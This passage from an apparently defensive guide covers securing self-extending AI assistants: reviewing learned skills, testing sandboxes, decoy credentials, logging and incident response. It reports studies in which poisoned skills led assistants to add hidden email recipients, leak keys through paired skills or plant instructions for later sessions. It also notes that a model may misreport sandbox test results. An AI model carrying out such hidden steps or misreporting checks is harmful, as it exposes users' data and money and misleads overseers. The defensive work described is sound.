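OpenClaw can undo all the changes from one background review, but it keeps only the ten newest versions of each skill. If the assistant revises a skill every day, the version from two weeks ago is gone. The user should therefore copy the skills, memory and settings together to a place the assistant can't reach, before switching learning on and after each promotion. The user should also restore them together, because a leftover note in memory could lead the assistant to write the same bad skill again.

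### What review costs

People let assistants extend themselves to save time, and working through a queue of drafts uses up some of it. In tests by Mao and colleagues, learning raised the success rate on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations. It also increased harm on malicious tasks in 17 of the 21, so the learning method that completes the most work could also be a more dangerous one.

OpenClaw has moved towards letting its assistant change skills faster, with less review beforehand. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin*, which covers the experimental version, advised users to allow automatic changes only in trusted workspaces, and only after reviewing some of the drafts held for approval. A later version held every new skill as a proposal and, by default, asked the user before the assistant applied it. The current version applies changes first and offers to undo them.

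Lin and colleagues' main test favours the older design. They tried to get 40 harmful items saved as skills. Hermes saved all 40 through its automatic learning, and when the items went through its security scanner, the scanner blocked only one. OpenClaw's approval queue, in a version from June 2026, held all 40, which kept them inactive while they waited for approval. The test didn't measure how many a user would have approved, but the low refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggest it could be most of them.

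Undoing a change helps only if somebody notices the change in time. OpenClaw shows a notice in its control panel, but notices in chat apps, where many people use it, are off by default. Restoring the old version of a skill also doesn't retrieve a file that the new version has already sent to a stranger.

The amount of review should depend on what the tool can reach. Automatic learning is reasonable for a skill that formats meeting notes, in an assistant with no network connection and no private files. A script that handles mail, money or other people's data should wait for review. If the assistant has written a plugin, the user or someone competent should always read the code before the assistant installs it.

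Most scripts don't need any of this because the assistant will never use them again. It can run them in the sandbox and delete them. If a script saves ten minutes each time and a review takes 15, the script has saved more time than the review took by the second use. OpenClaw also lets the user review waiting drafts in one batch, which is quicker than answering a question after every conversation.

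### The invoice script

The invoice script runs every month, so it is worth keeping. The assistant can write and run it in the container already set up for the skill.

Some likely errors are mundane. If the first scans all came from one country, the script may treat a comma as a thousands separator and misread an amount of 1.234,50 from another country. Or it may take the longest number on the page as the account number, which works until a supplier prints a longer customer number. SkillPoison involves the same kind of error, a rule that worked only for the examples, but here it can happen without an attacker.

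An error in the assistant's memory would cost more. If one false invoice lists new bank details for a supplier, an assistant trying to be helpful might save the account number for next time, which could misdirect every later payment to that supplier. Neither the script nor the assistant's learning should therefore be able to change the separate list of suppliers' accounts.

Before promotion, the script should process the invented invoices from the earlier trial, including the one with a hidden instruction, plus one in a foreign number format and one with a missing total. The code can then be reviewed in a separate conversation. A user who can't read code can still compare the output with the known totals and ask why the script needs any file or connection that the job doesn't obviously require.

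After that, the user stores the script and its hash in the approved list, with a note such as "reads scanned invoices from current suppliers, no network, writes four columns". If the user later wants to use the script for medical bills, or lets the everyday assistant run it on attachments straight from the mailbox, the note no longer describes its use and the script needs another check.

One advantage of a finished script over a skill is that it can run without the model. If the script uses an ordinary character-recognition library, it treats an instruction printed on an invoice as ordinary text, and no assistant reads it during the run. The user can start the script by hand each month and call on the assistant only when a new invoice layout breaks it. This also avoids a minor problem with OpenClaw's automatic mode, which archives learned skills after 30 days without activity. It could archive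 a monthly invoice skill just before the user needs it, although restoring the skill is easy.

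## Testing the sandbox, watching extensions and removing a bad one

The invoice job can now run in a container with no network, inside a virtual machine with a filter. These limits depend on settings, and a wrong setting is easy to miss because the assistant works just as well without a sandbox. So the user has to test the limits, watch what runs inside them and have a plan for an extension that turns out to be harmful.

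### Checking that the limits are in force

OpenClaw's inspection command is a good place to start. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs Tool Policy vs Elevated*, the command reports whether the current session is sandboxed, what access the session has to the working folder and which tools it can use.

OpenClaw's *Sandbox CLI* explains that changing a sandbox setting doesn't affect existing containers. By default, OpenClaw removes a container only after 24 idle hours, so one in regular use can keep its old settings indefinitely. A user who turns off network access on Monday may still have a connected container on Friday. One command lists the containers and shows whether each matches the current settings, and another removes them so that OpenClaw builds new ones.

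Four harmless checks then test what the sandbox does in practice.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Put a marked text file on the host, outside any shared folder, and try to open it from inside the sandbox | The tool that tried can't read that location | Whether other tools or other folders are closed |
| From inside, try to reach a harmless website that isn't permitted | The ordinary route to that site is blocked | Whether data could leave through a permitted service |
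| Use a decoy credential once, from outside the sandbox | The alarm works and reaches the user | Whether a thief would use the decoy |
| Create a marked file inside, reset the sandbox and look for the file | The reset erases changes in that location | Whether shared folders, saved skills and memory are clean |

The first two checks need a comparison. A connection may fail because the Wi-Fi is down rather than because the sandbox blocked it, so the user should also open the same website from the host. The user should also open a permitted file from inside the sandbox to confirm that it can read files at all. Reading the raw output is better than asking the assistant whether the test passed, because the model may misreport the result.

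The user should repeat the file check with every tool that can open files, including Claude Code's own file tools, which its sandbox doesn't cover. According to Arrange Act Assert, a programming blog, newer versions of Claude Code have a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading named credential files. The user can test this setting with the marked file.

For the network check, the user should try to connect to a site by name, to the same site by its numerical address, and to the home router, because a filter may treat them differently. This check would probably have revealed the earlier bug in Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

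Resetting a sandbox can bring a harmful file back. When OpenClaw resets a remote sandbox, it deletes the remote files and then copies in the current local ones, including any harmful ones already in the local folder. A sandbox that is missing from the sandbox list may also still exist. After one upgrade of Docker's desktop software, older sandboxes no longer appeared in the list but remained as ordinary containers with their stored data.

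The user should repeat the checks after every update, new extension or changed setting. An update can break a component the sandbox needs. If that happens, Anthropic's Claude Code by default shows a warning but keeps running commands.

All four checks make ordinary requests, so they can find a wrong setting but can't show how well the sandbox would resist code that exploits a kernel flaw, which is closer to what the container-escape benchmark tested.

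### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken, is a fake password or key that no legitimate program has a reason to use, so any attempt to log in with it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea to Spitzner, who also described fake accounts, files and database records. The online service Canarytokens supplies ready-made decoys.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against small language models acting as attackers. In the main study, a model tried to export protected records in 60 sessions under three conditions:

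| Condition | Records exported | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| A real key was exposed | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| The exposed key was gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy replaced the exposed key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented all the thefts, and the decoy added only detection. Each condition without the real key had no thefts in 20 sessions, which is still consistent with a true theft rate of up to about 16%. Detection can lead to a quick response. In a separate test on a cloud server, an attacker's login to a decoy service triggered a block within about 0.3 seconds, and all 100 requests from another client succeeded.

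In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real key exposed and put decoys elsewhere. The model found the real key and never touched a decoy, though Ghifiardi ran only one session for each of two arrangements. A decoy should therefore replace a credential in the place where a thief would look first, such as the assistant's settings file.

Assistants can also cause false alarms. In another trial, a legitimate assistant had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy it had found, so it lost access. The first response to an alarm should therefore be easy to reverse, such as pausing the assistant. Ghifiardi's system blocked clients for 15 minutes.

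A lack of alarms from decoys is weak evidence that an extension is safe. *Say Shibboleth*, a study of AI-driven attacks, notes that attacking assistants can recognise decoy systems and avoid them. Code in a container with no network access also can't use a decoy login from there, so an alarm would mean that the login had left the sandbox by some other route.

A decoy credential can also go into the text the model reads, while the software that runs its tools keeps the real one. If the decoy appears in a reply, the model has leaked something from its context. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) uses this arrangement but doesn't cover credentials that the model passes to a tool in a request, which is a large gap for an assistant that sends mail or calls web services.

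### What to record while an extension runs

A log is most useful when the user knows what the job should involve. The invoice job is simple enough to describe in advance.

| What to log | Normal for the invoices | Worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| File reads | This month's scans and the installed software | Browser data, login keys or the decoy |
| Files written | One spreadsheet and some temporary files | A new script, skill or instruction file |
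| Connections | The model's provider, during the run | Any other destination, or traffic after the job ends |
| Settings changes | None | A new permitted site, tool or plugin |
| Credential uses | The model provider's key | Any other key, or that key at an unusual time |

Jobs that download packages need a different description of normal traffic. GitLab describes normal traffic through a package service as short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. It suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist and any call to the service's administrative functions.

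The logs should be outside the sandbox because a program that can edit a log can remove its own traces. OpenClaw's main log is in a temporary folder on the Gateway's machine, and its conversation transcripts are among the Gateway's files. Both are outside the container in the usual setup, but in the invoice setup the whole Gateway is inside the virtual machine, so code that escaped the container could alter them. The network filter's log is on the host, so it is the most trustworthy. The host can fetch a copy of the other logs after each run, which is safer than letting the virtual machine write to a host folder.

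Other users of the same computer may be able to read OpenClaw's session logs, so the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* recommends that only the owner have access to the folder containing them.

### When the harmful step looks routine

A user who reads only the assistant's replies could miss an attack, because the assistant may still do what they asked. Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrap*, tested this with 141 ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email or transcribing a recording. In 91 tasks, an installed skill included a harmful step. The other 50 were harmless and were used to check whether assistants refused too often. All the tasks ran in a sandbox with fake credentials and simulated external services.

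In one task, the user asked the assistant to send a status email to one recipient. A template in the skill added a hidden second recipient, and some assistants emailed both. The user would have seen a normal email. More careful assistants wrote to the named recipient and explicitly rejected the hidden one.

The researchers ran each model alone with a few simple tools, and also ran most of them in a full assistant framework. The table gives results for the 91 malicious tasks. In the remaining runs, the assistant never reached the harmful step, did nothing clearly harmful, or left too little evidence to judge.

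| Model | Alone: attack succeeded | Alone: blocked | Framework | In the framework: attack succeeded | In the framework: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 0 | Codex | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 0 | Codex | 54 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 1 | Claude Code | 72 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 30 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | 48 | 1 | OpenClaw | 37 | 1 |
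| GLM 5.1 | 73 | 10 | OpenClaw | 44 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 58 | 1 | None | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 5 | None | – | – |

Models often completed the visible task and treated the harmful side effect as a normal part of it. Attacks succeeded most often when they changed system settings, planted instructions for later sessions or misused MCP connections, probably because these actions resemble ordinary setup work. The models were better at noticing hidden instructions in documents.

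Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked more attacks in Claude Code than when run alone, but more attacks also succeeded. Among runs where the attack was either blocked or successful, it blocked 64% alone and 63% in Claude Code. Claude Code seems mainly to have helped the model get further through each skill's steps, where it encountered more attacks. Claude Haiku's low count when run alone is also misleading, because 56 of its 91 runs were inconclusive.

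The OpenClaw results are unreliable. OpenClaw ran unstably with these models, and the outcomes in each of its rows add up to 100 tasks instead of 91. Zhuang and colleagues don't treat these results as evidence that OpenClaw protects users.

The counts show that a user can't rely on the model to notice a bad step. They don't measure how often real skills cause harm, since the researchers built 81 of the 91 malicious tasks themselves and balanced them across 16 kinds of harm. Existing scanners also missed many of these skills. The best one tested flagged 50 of the 91, and VirusTotal flagged none.

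The user should therefore compare what the assistant did with what the job required. Software can do much of this by listing every recipient, changed file and new setting after a run. For email, a fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped the hidden copy whether or not the model detected it.

### Harmless skills that combine into harm

Skills can cause harm together even when each does what its description says. In one example from *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one skill loads a program's settings, including its keys, and another sends data to a web address. If both are used in the same conversation, the second can send out the keys that the first has loaded.

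Zhou and colleagues collected 4,000 public skills and selected 560 pairs whose functions could combine into one of eight kinds of harm. About 98% of the skills in those pairs passed each of three scanners. The researchers then ran the pairs in OpenClaw. When the request helped connect the two skills, unmodified pairs caused the intended harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini.

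These requests helped the attack considerably. In the example with the keys, the request told the assistant to contact an outside address. With plain, harmless requests, the selected pairs of skills caused harm in 17.0% of cases and randomly chosen pairs in 3.1%. The random pairs are closer to what someone would have after installing two skills for unrelated reasons.

An attacker who can edit the skills succeeds much more often. After the researchers made small changes to both skills in each pair, the rates with the more helpful requests rose to 73.8% and 32.1%. Between 92% and 97% of the edited skills still passed the scan, depending on the scanner.

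*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined how often two skills that are safe individually are risky together. The study found 651 ClawHub skills that were individually safe by its rules, which form 211,575 pairs. Its software flagged 22.25% of the pairs for a risky combination, such as reading files and connecting to the internet. A human audit of 200 flagged combinations suggested that about 18.2% were real risks. If the same rate holds for flagged pairs, about 4% of all pairs are real risks.

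At that rate, someone with ten such skills, chosen at random, would have 45 pairs and should expect about 1.8 of them to be risky. A risky pair causes harm only if the model uses the skills together in a harmful way. When Wang and colleagues directly asked for a harmful action, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted it in all 39 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When only the installed skills changed, models complied most often with none installed, so the model's tendency to comply mattered more than the particular pair.

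Checking extensions one at a time helps find malicious ones, but it can't show that a set is safe. Each new extension should prompt a check of the whole set. Even checking every pair may not be enough. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the path a particular task takes through several skills, including what each skill passes to the next.

Nobody can test every path the assistant might take, so it is more practical to remove an ability that harmful paths need. A sandbox with no network access would stop a skill that reads settings and a skill that sends data from together leaking keys, provided the assistant had no other way to send data. Using each unverified skill in its own conversation and container also keeps the two skills apart.

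### Responding to a harmful extension

If an extension appears to have caused harm, the order of the response matters:

1. Stop the assistant. For OpenClaw, this means stopping the Gateway, because a task can continue after the user closes the chat.
2. Cut its network access at the filter or disconnect the machine. This also stops any program the extension left running.
3. Copy the logs, transcripts and extension files to another machine. Do this before restarting, because many systems clear temporary folders when they restart.
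4. Revoke and replace every credential the assistant could use, from a different device.
5. Inspect the assistant's memory, saved tools, settings and scheduled tasks for changes.
6. Rebuild from a clean state that predates the extension.
7. Tell the people affected, and report the extension to the registry.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* uses a slightly different order, with credentials replaced straight after stopping the Gateway and evidence collected at the end. The order matters little if copying the logs takes two minutes, but if somebody is already using a stolen login, the user should revoke that login first.

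Semgrep's *OpenClaw Security Engineer's Cheat Sheet* (2026) advises assuming that every secret the assistant could access is compromised. For OpenClaw, these include the Gateway's password or token, chat logins and keys for model providers. The user should change the email account's password first. They should also sign out every existing session and look for new forwarding rules, since either could let a thief keep access after the password changes.

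Uninstalling a bad extension leaves most of the cleanup undone. Stolen credentials still work, and changes the extension made elsewhere remain in place. In one AgentTrap task, a skill for creating other skills also left a hidden instruction file that could influence later sessions and would remain after the skill was deleted.

Removing an extension from the registry does not delete installed copies, and the removal may come late. In February 2026, Semgrep described ClawHub's removal process as immature and slower than it could be.

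The clean state has to come from a copy the extension could never change. Resetting OpenClaw's sandbox isn't enough if the harmful file is in a folder the new sandbox will use. The user should restore the skills, memory and settings together, as with self-written tools, and then repeat the four checks.

### A wrong account number in the spreadsheet

Suppose the user chose the registry skill for the invoices after all. In the third month, the import script rejects a row because the account number isn't on the list of suppliers' accounts. The scan shows the supplier's usual number, but the spreadsheet has a different one with valid check digits, so the user should treat this as an attack.

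The user first checks whether any payment has gone to the wrong account. If one has, the user calls the bank before doing anything else, because the bank may still be able to stop the transfer. Otherwise, the user shuts down the second Gateway, disconnects the virtual machine and saves a copy of it along with the filter's log.

The only credential this installation could use was the key for the model's provider, which an intermediary held outside the virtual machine. Replacing that key is quick and worth doing. The skill never had access to the mail and bank logins. If the user had installed the skill in the everyday assistant, they would also have to replace those logins and every password saved in the browser.

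The user can check the filter's log for signs that the invoices leaked. If it contains only connections to the provider, and the intermediary always used the user's own key, the invoices probably didn't leak. If it shows a successful connection to any other site, the user would need to tell every supplier whose details were in the scans. Either way, the user should warn the supplier whose account number was changed, and send ClawHub the skill's name, version and hash.

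The user then deletes the virtual machine and builds a new one from an image made before the skill was installed, without copying over the old assistant's memory. The user also needs to check the two earlier spreadsheets against the original scans, because the skill may have altered amounts as well as account numbers. If the everyday assistant opened either spreadsheet, the user needs to inspect that assistant's memory and saved skills too.
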